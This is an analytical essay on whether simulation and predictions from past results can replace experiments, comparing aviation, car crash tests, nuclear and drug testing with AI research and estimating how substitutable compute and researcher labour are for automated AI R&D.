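Engineers use computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to calculate how air flows around an aircraft. They divide the surrounding space into millions of small cells, and a computer works out the speed and pressure of the air in each one. Designers can then compare wing shapes without building a model of every shape.

*Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) reports that Boeing used computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to cut the number of wings it tested in wind tunnels from 77 around 1980 to 11 for the 787, developed in the 2000s. Slides from Boeing (2008) give the same counts and show simulation runs rising as much as 60-fold. In a press release, Boeing (2003) gave a vaguer starting figure of "more than 50" wing configurations for the 767 and predicted no more than a dozen for the 787. Over about 25 years, a large increase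 in simulation replaced roughly 80% to 85% of this one kind of test.

Tunnel use as a whole did not fall. In *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (2010), Kraft, who worked at a US Air Force test centre, reported that the average number of tunnel hours needed to develop an aircraft had grown for 30 years, even though tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. Engineers compared fewer shapes but needed more measurements of each. Modern military aircraft rely on computerised controls, which need accurate data for the whole range of speeds and manoeuvres, and CFD could not provide it. Simulation may have added to this demand by helping engineers design more complicated aircraft. Kraft noted that the growing complexity of aircraft had offset all the advances in computing.

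Demand for wind tunnels has persisted. NASA opened its first major new wind tunnel in more than 40 years on July 31, 2026 (NASA, 2026). In Aerospace America's *Collaboration Key to Advancing High-Confidence Design Analysis Tools* (2025), NASA's Rich Wahls said that computations are "not mature enough to eliminate the need for wind tunnels". He also said that designers now need fewer physical models, and that confidence in simulation had grown substantially in the previous five or six years.

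The aviation industry had less reason to replace its experiments than an AI company would. Kraft estimated that eliminating wind tunnels would save only a fraction of a percent of the cost of developing an aircraft, and that the larger benefit would be finishing months or years sooner. Tinoco attributes Boeing's adoption of computational fluid dynamics to "desperation". In the 1980s its designers could not meet their drag targets by trial and error, so they turned to simulation to find better wings, and the savings in tunnel time were partly a side effect.

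### Crash tests, nuclear tests and animal studies

Simulating car crashes became practical in the mid-1980s, when engineers calculated how the body of a Volkswagen Polo would crumple against a concrete wall. Carmakers now simulate a design many times before they crash a real car, so they build fewer early prototypes, though they publish few figures on the reduction. They still crash finished cars to satisfy regulators and safety-rating programmes. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has begun to use simulations for some additional crash conditions, but it first checks the carmaker's simulation model against physical tests.

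Nuclear weapons testing is the most complete case of replacement. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, then stopped. For more than three decades afterwards, its laboratories maintained the weapons without a nuclear explosion, using records of the old tests, simulation and smaller experiments. In 1996 their fastest computer performed about a trillion operations a second, and by 2024 the fastest performed over a million times as many. The smaller experiments also became elaborate. Scientists detonate explosives around plutonium in amounts and shapes that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and they use giant lasers to create some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon.

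But the laboratories' goal had changed. Before 1992 they used tests to develop new designs, and afterwards they mainly had to show that existing weapons would still work as they aged, so they tried to keep refurbished weapons close to designs they had already tested. Automated AI researchers would be looking for new designs, which is work the weapons laboratories largely gave up.

Drug safety testing is at a much earlier stage. In December 2022 the United States dropped a 1938 legal requirement for animal tests before human trials. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a roadmap that aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. It starts with monoclonal antibodies, because these drugs target human proteins and animal tests are often a poor guide to their effects in people. The proposed replacements include computer models and human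 cells grown to imitate organs. In December 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten or skip six-month studies in monkeys, but human trials remain compulsory.

An animal study is a substitute for a human one, much as a small training run is for a large one, so a simulation can sometimes be the better substitute. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues at Oxford simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells and correctly classified the risk of dangerous heart rhythms for 89% of the drugs. They put the accuracy of comparable animal studies at about 75%. They could measure the simulations' accuracy only because doctors had already given the drugs to people.

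### Why some tests remain

A simulator has to match experiments before engineers will rely on it. Tinoco describes this validation as "never-ending" and says it is hard without a lot of experimental data. Agreement at two or three conditions can mislead, so engineers compare results across many speeds, angles and shapes. They also concentrate on differences, adding one constant correction to all the simulated drag figures and then checking whether the simulation gives the right difference between two wings. Similarly, a scaling law can correctly predict which of two training methods is better while getting both losses wrong.

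Choosing which measurement to compare a simulation against also takes judgement. A Boeing team spent nearly a year trying to make CFD match the measured position of a shock wave on a wing. The position turned out to depend so strongly on the exact speed and angle that no simulation could have matched it reliably.

In another case, judgement made up for the lack of a test. Engineers from many organisations used supposedly validated codes to predict how a small fairing would change an aircraft's drag, and their answers varied widely. Tinoco discarded the predictions that showed implausible airflow where the wing meets the body, and the rest agreed much better. NASA's wind tunnel test, at least a year after the simulations, confirmed the remaining predictions. Automated researchers could do much of this checking, but confidence in the method still came from the wind tunnel test.

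Simulators are least reliable far from the conditions in which engineers have validated them. Computational fluid dynamics works well for an airliner in normal cruise but much less well when air separates from the wing, as in violent manoeuvres. More computing helps only slowly, because doubling the resolution of a three-dimensional flow simulation takes 16 times the computation. Engineers also still test unfamiliar designs in wind tunnels. In December 2025, for example, NASA and Boeing tested a model of an airliner with very long, thin wings held up by struts.

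Engineers still run the final physical tests because failure is expensive. Air & Space Magazine's *Then & Now* describes Boeing loading a full-size structural section of a 787 wing until it broke, to help show that the wings could carry 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Kraft reports that flight tests of military aircraft reveal ten structural flaws on average, even after extensive simulation and ground testing, and that fixing one can cost up to $1 billion. These flaws usually appear where major systems meet, because engineers find it hard to simulate those systems together.

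### When the experiment is itself a computation

Simulation saved money in these fields because a calculation costs less than a wind-tunnel model, a car or a nuclear test. AI researchers cannot make the same substitution, because a training run is already a calculation and simulating it exactly would require the same arithmetic.

In a thought experiment that Forethought tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which is the extreme case of exact simulation. If their thinking needed no chips, progress would have no ceiling even with compute fixed, so a CES function with a negative ρ, which implies a ceiling, would be wrong for infinite labour.

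This point matters little at realistic quantities of labour. A person who needed ten seconds for each operation would take about 300 billion years to do the 10^18 FLOP in the smallest training run of the earlier scaling-law example. A CES function could therefore be wrong as labour approaches infinity and still describe a millionfold increase in labour accurately.

When the researchers are AI systems, the exchange makes the compute shortage worse. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, performs about 74 billion operations for each one. Even at one token per step of arithmetic, it would need about 7 × 10^28 FLOP to work through the same small training run, over a thousand times Epoch AI's highest estimate for training GPT-4o.

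Thinking saves compute only when it finds a shortcut, such as a mathematical argument that settles the question or a pattern in earlier results. Even then, it uses chips that could run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes from this that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the company's best people. This conclusion would hold if a copy's thinking used about as much compute as the experiments it replaced, but predicting a result can take far less compute than obtaining it.

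### Predicting results from past experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how well a language model could predict the results of 2,653 experiments in nine research setups, from training small language models to speeding up a finished one. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a description of a setup and a proposed change, and asked how much the change would improve the result. In some trials they also gave it records of past experiments. They then compared its ranking of the changes with the ranking by measured improvement.

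The average rank correlation over five setups was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setup. In a separate test on five setups for training small language models, records from the other four setups raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The table converts these correlations into the share of pairs ranked correctly, assuming normally distributed results. It also includes an earlier experiment on pairs of ideas from conference papers, reported in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025).

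| Predictor | Past results supplied | Pairs correct without them | Pairs correct with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | Training on 6,000 pairs of older ideas | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Wang and colleagues) | Records from the same setup | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Wang and colleagues) | Records from other setups | 72% | 77% |

The best of these figures is close to the 80% that small training runs achieved in *DataDecide*, and predictions cost even less than those runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring a batch of 16 proposals cost about $6.30, compared with $127 for a typical experiment, so each prediction cost about 0.3% as much as the experiment it might replace. Scoring would pay for itself if it avoided one wasted experiment for every 20 batches. However, the tasks differ from those in *DataDecide*, and the $6.30 excludes the cost of the records,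 which took 171,862 hours on H100 chips for the full set, or about $500,000 at the same prices.

Human experts may be no better at picking the stronger of two ideas. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, Wen and colleagues' system was right for 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the experts' score to 60%. The system was also right for 63.6% of pairs in a small test on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

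Even weak predictions can help an AI agent that has more ideas than it can test. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that chose the better of two machine-learning solutions only 61.5% of the time, yet an agent that used its predictions to decide what to run reached its final performance six times as fast. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain. Choosing experiments by reasoning alone raised an agent's average score on a set of research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments first raised it to 0.729. Reasoning alone therefore gave about 60% of the improvement, and the rest came from pilot experiments, which required extra computation.

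### More thought or more data

The most informative comparison in Wang and colleagues' work is between more reasoning and access to records of past experiments. On one setup, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, without records, increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Supplying records of 320 past experiments at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the worst with records did better than the best without them. Extra reasoning was a poor substitute for experimental data, which favours the sceptics' view that research labour and compute are complements.

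A laboratory can reuse its records many times, though, so past compute can reduce the compute it needs now. Large AI companies presumably have records of far more experiments than Wang and colleagues could produce, including unpublished failures. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep adding to its records, and automated researchers could read all of them before choosing each experiment, which no human team could do.

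Records of past experiments become less useful as research moves away from them. Simple statistical predictors, which estimate a result from similar past experiments, had average rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 within a setup, but 0.36 and 0.25 on a new one. One predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The new setup already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, presumably because it understood what the change would do. This kind of understanding could let automated researchers predict results further from past experiments than older methods can.

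Nobody has shown that this kind of prediction works for the largest models. All the language models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had fewer than 200 million parameters, and they did not test whether records from small models predict the effects of changes on much larger ones. The proposed changes were also mostly adjustments to known recipes. Past data would be least reliable for a design as new as the Transformer once was, as they are for the airliner with the strut-braced wings.

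The practical gains so far are modest. In each of eight rounds of a simulated research project, each predictor saw 16 new proposals and chose three experiments. The best final improvement was 15.8% larger when the model had records from the same setup than when it had no records, and 11.6% larger when it had records from other setups. When Opus 5 picked three of 16 proposals on one setup, records reduced the average shortfall from the best proposal from 0.0028 to 0.0007 on the scale the researchers used. Both shortfalls are smaller than the random variation between repeated runs of an unchanged recipe, which was typically about 0.005.

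Results vary between runs of the same experiment, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of their experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect predictor would have about a third of the error of one that used the previous score as its prediction. A laboratory can average out this variation only by running the experiment more than once, which takes more compute.

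As in aviation, better prediction may also increase the demand for experiments. If automated researchers can discard most bad ideas in advance, the remaining experiments are more likely to be worth running, which makes an extra chip more valuable. But AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers, because the final training run that checks their predictions at full size also produces the model they want to release, whereas Boeing had to destroy a wing section to finish testing it.

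## What data from AI companies say about substitution

The sceptics took their elasticity of substitution from data on American factories. Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate it from AI company data, and they got one estimate far above 1 and another near zero.

### Estimating σ from prices and staff numbers

A company that wants to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If research effort is a CES function, the cheapest mix satisfies

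ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They gave each company its own constant, to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

Many of the figures are rough estimates. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. DeepMind's accounts give its total spending on staff for 2014–2023, and OpenAI's give the same figure for 2016–2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the remaining wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They took the price of compute from cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Research compute was the hardest to measure, so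 they assumed it was one third of the compute each company used to train its published models that year.

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Using the larger standard error, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.9.

The alternative version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This adds a term for the size of training runs to the equation and lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. The 95% interval,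 about −0.9 to 0.7, is entirely below 1. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because standard errors are unreliable with only four companies.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. The table gives standard errors in brackets. In every row except the last, these allow for errors in the data.

| Data used | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
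|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is fair for the experiments column, but the estimates in the compute column vary more. Calculating compute prices differently moves the estimate from 2.58 to just below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is consistent with 1. The last row uses general wage levels near each company to address the possibility that something else, such as better research tools, raised both wages and the use of compute. These wage levels should affect what the company pays but not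 how it does research.

### Why one assumption reverses the answer

An invented example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its former level relative to wages, and companies respond by using 400 times as much research compute per employee. The implied σ is ln 400/ln 10, or 2.6. Suppose also that the number of employees doubles and the largest training runs become 800 times as big. Total research compute has also grown 800-fold, so a company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Each experiment costs 80 times as much relative to wages, but the number per employee has only halved. Measured this way, the implied σ is ln 2/ln 80, or 0.16.

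If researchers learn from computation at any scale, companies bought far more of it as it got cheaper. If researchers learn only from runs close to the size of the largest models, companies barely cut back on those runs as they got more expensive.

The one-third assumption is especially damaging to the experiments version, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once the regression controls for the size of training runs, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate near zero therefore means that, for training runs of a given size, companies employed about as many people whether compute was cheap or expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

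The assumed ratio of research to training compute comes from reports that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI finds it unclear what the two categories cover. Estimates by Denain and Wu imply that OpenAI spent about $9 on other research and development compute for every dollar spent on final training runs, 28 times the assumed ratio. An error of that size would not affect the estimates of σ if it stayed constant, because each company's constant would absorb it, but a change in the ratio over time would affect them. If the companies in the example had also increased the number of experiments per training run fourfold, the baseline estimate of σ would rise to 3.2 and the other estimate would fall below zero.

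Better algorithms may also make each unit of research compute more useful, in which case the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the rental rate. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient over the same period, companies would have 40,000 times as much useful compute per employee at a thousandth of the price, and the baseline σ would drop from 2.6 to 1.5. The experiments version would not change, because better algorithms improve the largest runs and the test runs equally.

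Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline has better data. But they also point out that allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were the right model. More than a year later, Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Short run or long run

Although the observations are yearly, they mainly reflect the long-run response, because compute got steadily cheaper throughout the period. Suppose that each year a company closes half the gap between its actual compute per employee and the amount that would suit current prices. If prices fall at a constant rate, the company stays a fixed percentage behind, and its compute per employee grows as fast as it would with instant adjustment. The regression would therefore give the long-run elasticity. It would give the same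 number if the company closed only a tenth of the gap each year, so we could not use the data to estimate how long redesign takes.

Real prices did not fall perfectly smoothly, so the estimates mix short-run and long-run substitution to some degree. Separating them would require comparing the effects of this year's prices with the effects of earlier years' prices. That is nearly impossible with 27 observations, especially as DeepSeek has only two years of data and all four companies faced similar falls in the price of compute.

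Steady trends also make it hard to tell what caused what. Over the same decade, companies became convinced that larger models work better, and investors gave them far more money. Both changes would have raised compute per employee even at constant prices, and the regression would attribute much of that rise to cheaper compute. If so, the baseline σ is too high. Labour was also becoming more expensive relative to compute, whereas automated research would make it relatively cheaper.

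### Wages and budgets that may not fit the model

The regression assumes that companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the measured price. But a laboratory that doubles its staff in a year has to pay for recruitment and training as well as wages. Large buyers of chips get discounts, and may still have to wait for delivery. If hiring became harder over time, companies would have used more compute per employee for reasons unrelated to the price of compute. Average wages also hide differences in ability. No company could hire people who think 30 times faster, so the data don't show what such researchers could do with the same chips.

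Company budgets can help test these assumptions, since a company that minimises costs should divide its spending in proportion to how much each input contributes to output. One critic of the estimates guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its compute would multiply it by only 1.18. Labour would then contribute about 2.4 times as much as compute. But the critic estimated that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute, so the two ratios differ by a factor of about nine. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 3.5.

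These guesses may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when a company does not minimise costs, its budget reflects what it believes each input is worth. But a company that cannot hire fast enough may spend little on labour while valuing it highly. Forecasters have no better figures. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts labour's share at 0.12 to 0.35 and describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses".

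σ may also have changed. The baseline estimate is lower for 2020 onwards than for the whole period, although the difference is well within the margin of error. If σ really is falling as models grow, automated research could speed up for a while and then slow down once σ dropped below 1.

### What the past decade implies

Greenblatt makes an argument that does not rely on wage data. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet showed how much neural networks could gain from graphics chips. He estimates that over the next 13 years, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or perhaps four. If σ had been constant and well below 1, such uneven growth should have made one of the two inputs nearly worthless.

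The table shows the size of this effect for the CES function, assuming labour grows by three orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that in 2012 an extra 1% of either input would have sped up research by 0.5%.

| ρ | σ | Gain from 1% more compute by 2025 | Gain from 1% more labour by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 0.24% | 0.76% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.09% | 0.91% |
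| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.01% | 0.99% |

The manufacturing value of σ (bottom row) implies that companies now spend about 1% of their research budgets on compute, but compute is actually their largest research cost. Assuming instead that the inputs are balanced today implies that 1% more researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only 0.01%. The low σ could also fit the data if better tools had kept labour's contribution growing as fast as compute's, but those tools would have had to make each researcher about 100,000 times as productive.

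Davidson found this persuasive against the simple CES function, and said it strengthened his view that ρ should be above −0.2 if one uses that function at all. But he thought the argument was much weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude and has probably fallen a little. He guessed that research labour had grown about 100-fold in a decade, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. With a constant number of experiments, ten times the labour and a ρ of −0.4, the gain from 1% more experiments rises from 0.5% to 0.72%. Experiments become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers are still useful, which roughly matches what companies report. Companies also need more compute each year just to run the same number of large experiments, which explains why they spend so much on it.

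The past decade is therefore strong evidence against the sceptics' original combination of assumptions, that raw compute is the input and that σ is about 0.7. It is compatible with both of Whitfill and Wu's results.

In his other argument, Greenblatt imagines a company with OpenAI's chips, whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, he argues, a company whose staff thought ten times faster and were all as good as OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times faster, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers stopped at today's level. Davidson replied that researchers at real companies constantly ask for more compute, whereas the slow company would not have time to use what it had. He concluded that real companies are nearer the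 point where compute limits progress. He conceded, though, that the slow company could still use extra chips to search automatically through many designs, and called the example probably the best argument against the experiments version.

Greenblatt also suggested a way to keep a ceiling without contradicting history. Extra compute might always speed up progress, while labour multiplies that progress by a factor that eventually stops rising, however much compute there is. Compute could then be a bottleneck, but labour could not. A simple formula with this property is

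Y = K^a × 10L/(L + 9)

where a is positive and today's compute K and labour L both equal 1. With a tenth of the labour, progress is nine times slower, much as in the imaginary company. Ten times the labour makes it 5.3 times faster, and no amount of labour can make it more than ten times faster. Slow researchers can thus be a severe handicap even if fast ones run into a ceiling. But this formula also implies that 1% more labour would speed up today's research by 0.9%, which is hard to square with how little of their budgets companies spend on staff.

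Greenblatt thought it odd that labour would eventually become worthless in such a model even if compute grew alongside it. Davidson found this less strange, because very small experiments may be uninformative about very large models and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment. But he doubted that these limits would matter before research was ten times faster. The growth of compute since 2012 cannot settle this, because the formula is consistent with any amount of growth.

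### Measurements that could separate the horizons

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a company with 900 times its present cognitive labour, whose compute kept growing at the usual rate. Most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and their estimates suggested that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. In the CES function with α = 0.5, that range corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 0.93. The researchers were contacts of the interviewers, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

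Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show how much each input matters now, but they would be of little use for estimating σ. With α at 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.38 if ρ is −0.4, and no manager can judge such a small difference. Asking about 30 times the researchers would be more useful, because the factors would be 5.5 and 3.2, but managers have no experience with an increase that large.

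An experiment could supply that experience. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour too, and varying AI labour instead of human labour to save money. Another advantage of AI labour is that a company can increase it 30-fold for one team and remove it a month later. The results would apply to automated research only to the extent that the AI systems could do the whole job, because otherwise the team's human members might become the bottleneck.

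To separate short-run from long-run substitution, a company would have to keep measuring productivity after changing the ratio of labour to compute. Suppose it gives some teams 30 times the labour with the same compute, and leaves other teams unchanged. In Jones's formula, with a short-run ρ of −0.4 and a long-run elasticity of 1, the first teams would immediately become 3.2 times as productive as the others. Their advantage would grow towards 5.5 as they redesigned their methods. The adjustment half-life would be the time it took to reach 4.7, when the redesign was half complete on a logarithmic scale. If the elasticity were the same in the short and long run, the advantage would stay at 3.2. The comparison teams are needed because general improvements in algorithms would make everyone more productive during the experiment. The two groups would also have to avoid sharing methods, which is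 difficult inside one company.

Small teams could not show whether the results hold for near-frontier experiments, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that few organisations have enough compute to test that. Companies could learn something from changes that happen anyway, such as the opening of a new data centre or the rapid spread of AI agents through OpenAI's research organisation in 2026, but outsiders would need to see the companies' records. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on experiment compute over time, along with separate staff numbers for researchers and engineers, and what they spend on inference for research. They found no data on inference spending for research. With the data on experiment compute and staff, Whitfill and Wu could replace the one-third assumption and the undivided headcounts in their regression.

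## How fast research could be reorganised

Nobody has measured the adjustment half-life of AI research, so estimates have to start from the work involved in reorganising it. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could do this in days or weeks instead of years or decades. Forethought gives no supporting calculation, but a researcher who thinks 30 times faster than a person would get through 60 weeks of thought in two weeks. The claim is plausible if thinking accounts for nearly all of the delay, but much less so if laboratories spend a large part of that time waiting for experiments to finish.

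### Where the time goes

A laboratory that wants to use less compute first has to find out which part of its research uses too much. It then has to devise a better technique, test it, rebuild its software around it and get everyone to adopt it. The table breaks down a hypothetical redesign that takes human researchers a year.

| Step | Weeks of researchers' work | Weeks of waiting for runs or people | Total weeks if researchers work 30 times faster |
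|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the bottleneck | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Devising a technique | 9 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Testing it | 6 | 12 | 12.2 |
| Rebuilding tools | 15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adopting it | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Total | 36 | 16 | 17.2 |

Working 30 times faster makes this redesign only three times faster, and even if thinking took no time, 16 weeks of waiting would remain. If the test runs took two weeks and nobody had to wait for anything else, the total would be just over three weeks, close to Davidson's estimate. The dispute is therefore mostly about the waiting times in the second column.

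Finding the bottleneck should become much faster, because it is mostly a matter of reading logs and past results. Laboratories don't yet leave this work to AI systems. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. This measure may understate the agents' role in planning, because planning takes few words.

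AI systems can speed up the invention of new techniques only if they can do that work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' poor performance at such work as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether it prevents AI systems from improving themselves. This may be changing. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Davidson's claim is about AI systems that can do the whole job. Agents' weakness at invention is a reason to expect such systems later, but not a reason to expect research to be reorganised slowly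 once they exist.

### Testing a technique

It takes more evidence to trust a new way of doing research than to trust a single new algorithm, because the laboratory will rely on it for many later decisions. Imagine a cheap small-scale test that has picked the better of two ideas 80% of the time. To be reasonably sure that its true success rate is above 70%, a laboratory needs about 64 comparisons for which it also knows the large-scale answer. (With 64 comparisons, two standard errors come to ten percentage points.)

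If each of the 64 comparisons takes two new near-frontier experiments, the laboratory has to run 128 experiments. At the 18 a week estimated earlier for OpenAI, that would use the whole experiment budget for seven weeks. Comparing 12 ideas with one another gives 66 pairs from 12 large experiments, which would take under five days. But the pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than 64 separate comparisons would.

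Good records could shorten this step further. A laboratory could check whether the small-scale test would have predicted the results of large runs it has already done, so it would need new compute only for the small runs. Automated researchers could do this for the whole archive. The archive is least useful for kinds of ideas that nobody has yet tried at large scale, which are the ones where a laboratory most needs to know whether the test works.

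### Experiments that have to follow one another

Davidson himself has raised the objection that some experiments cannot start until researchers know the result of the last one. If research depends on long chains of such experiments, progress is limited by how many can be run one after another in a day, and extra chips may not raise that number. He expects this to slow progress to some extent and concedes that Greenblatt's argument from the growth of compute since 2012 does not answer the objection.

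Davidson doubts that it sets a firm cap, because the same reasoning would imply that other sciences gain nothing from expanding beyond a certain size, and none has reached that point. This argument is stronger over decades than over weeks, since other sciences had time to change their methods as they grew. He also thinks that researchers could make experiments much better and faster than the objection assumes.

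A rough calculation gives some support to both sides. If OpenAI ran its 18 weekly near-frontier experiments one at a time, using all the available chips for each, one would finish about every nine hours. A chain of 20 would take eight days. People who checked the result every morning and then started the next run would need 20 days. Automated researchers who responded at once would save 12 of those days, but thinking even faster would save almost no more time.

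A laboratory can't always shorten a run by using more chips, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced. At one second per step, 100,000 steps take 28 hours, and 20 such runs in sequence take 23 days. Engineers can process more data in each step and take fewer steps, but beyond some point the extra data adds little.

Reinforcement learning may take longer, because the model has to attempt a task before it can learn from the attempt. If each attempt lasts an hour and each training step waits for the attempts to finish, 200 steps take more than eight days. Twenty such runs in a row would take five and a half months. Developers can shorten these runs by generating text faster or by starting new attempts before the last update is complete, but training models on longer tasks lengthens them.

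When a run can't use all the chips, a laboratory can use the spare ones to save time. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and the result determines which experiment comes next. Researchers could run the first experiment, both possible second ones and all four possible third ones together, finishing three rounds in the time of one. This takes seven experiments instead of three. If a single run could use every chip, running all seven at once would take longer than running three in sequence. Smaller experiments are a better option where they are informative enough, because they save both compute and time.

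### The race between labour and techniques

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the supply of labour is growing. In Jones's formula, L is the labour a laboratory has and L\* is the labour for which its techniques are suited. Let the logarithm of L grow at a constant rate g, and let redesign close the gap between the two at a rate δ:

d(ln L\*)/dt = δ × (ln L − ln L\*)

The gap widens until redesign closes it as fast as new labour opens it, and it settles at g/δ. The rate δ is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the adjustment half-life. With compute fixed and α = 0.5, the formula for output as a share of what fully adjusted techniques would yield simplifies to

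[cosh(ρ × gap/2)]^(1/ρ)

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). For small gaps, the loss is about |ρ| × gap²/8, so halving the half-life cuts the loss to a quarter.

If labour grows tenfold a year, g is 2.30. A half-life of three months makes δ 2.77, and the gap settles at 0.83. The laboratory's techniques then suit the amount of labour it had about four months earlier, a little under half of what it has now. With ρ at −0.4, output is about 3% below its fully adjusted level.

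With a five-year half-life, labour has grown 100,000-fold after five years, but the techniques suit only 25 times the original amount. This gap, 8.3 in natural logs, is still widening, and output is about 8% of what it would be if the techniques had fully adjusted. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of the starting pace.

| Adjustment half-life | After 1 year (10 times the labour) | After 3 years (1,000 times) | After 5 years (100,000 times) |
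|---|---|---|---|
| Instant adjustment | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |
| 3 months | 3.1 | 31 | 306 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 21 | 195 |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 8.3 | 26 |
| Techniques never change | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

At this rate of growth, a reorganisation with a half-life of three months is almost as good as one that takes days or weeks, so Davidson's argument does not depend on the faster one. The first column also shows that a laboratory could learn little from its first year, because even techniques that never change would yield over three-quarters of the best possible output in that year.

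A software intelligence explosion could increase labour much faster. If labour grew tenfold every month and the half-life were three months, output after three months would be about 11 times the starting pace, or 34% of the 32 times it would reach with full adjustment. Keeping the loss to 3% would require a half-life of about a week. The fastest scenarios therefore require roughly Davidson's "days or weeks".

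Labour could also arrive all at once, as in Forethought's scenario of a 900-fold increase. Under the old techniques, with ρ at −0.4, research would immediately speed up 4.8 times. It would reach about 17 times the original pace after one half-life and 26 times after two, and eventually approach 30 times. Most of the benefit would come early, provided that half-finished redesigns work. The partly electrified cotton mills give some reason to doubt that they would.

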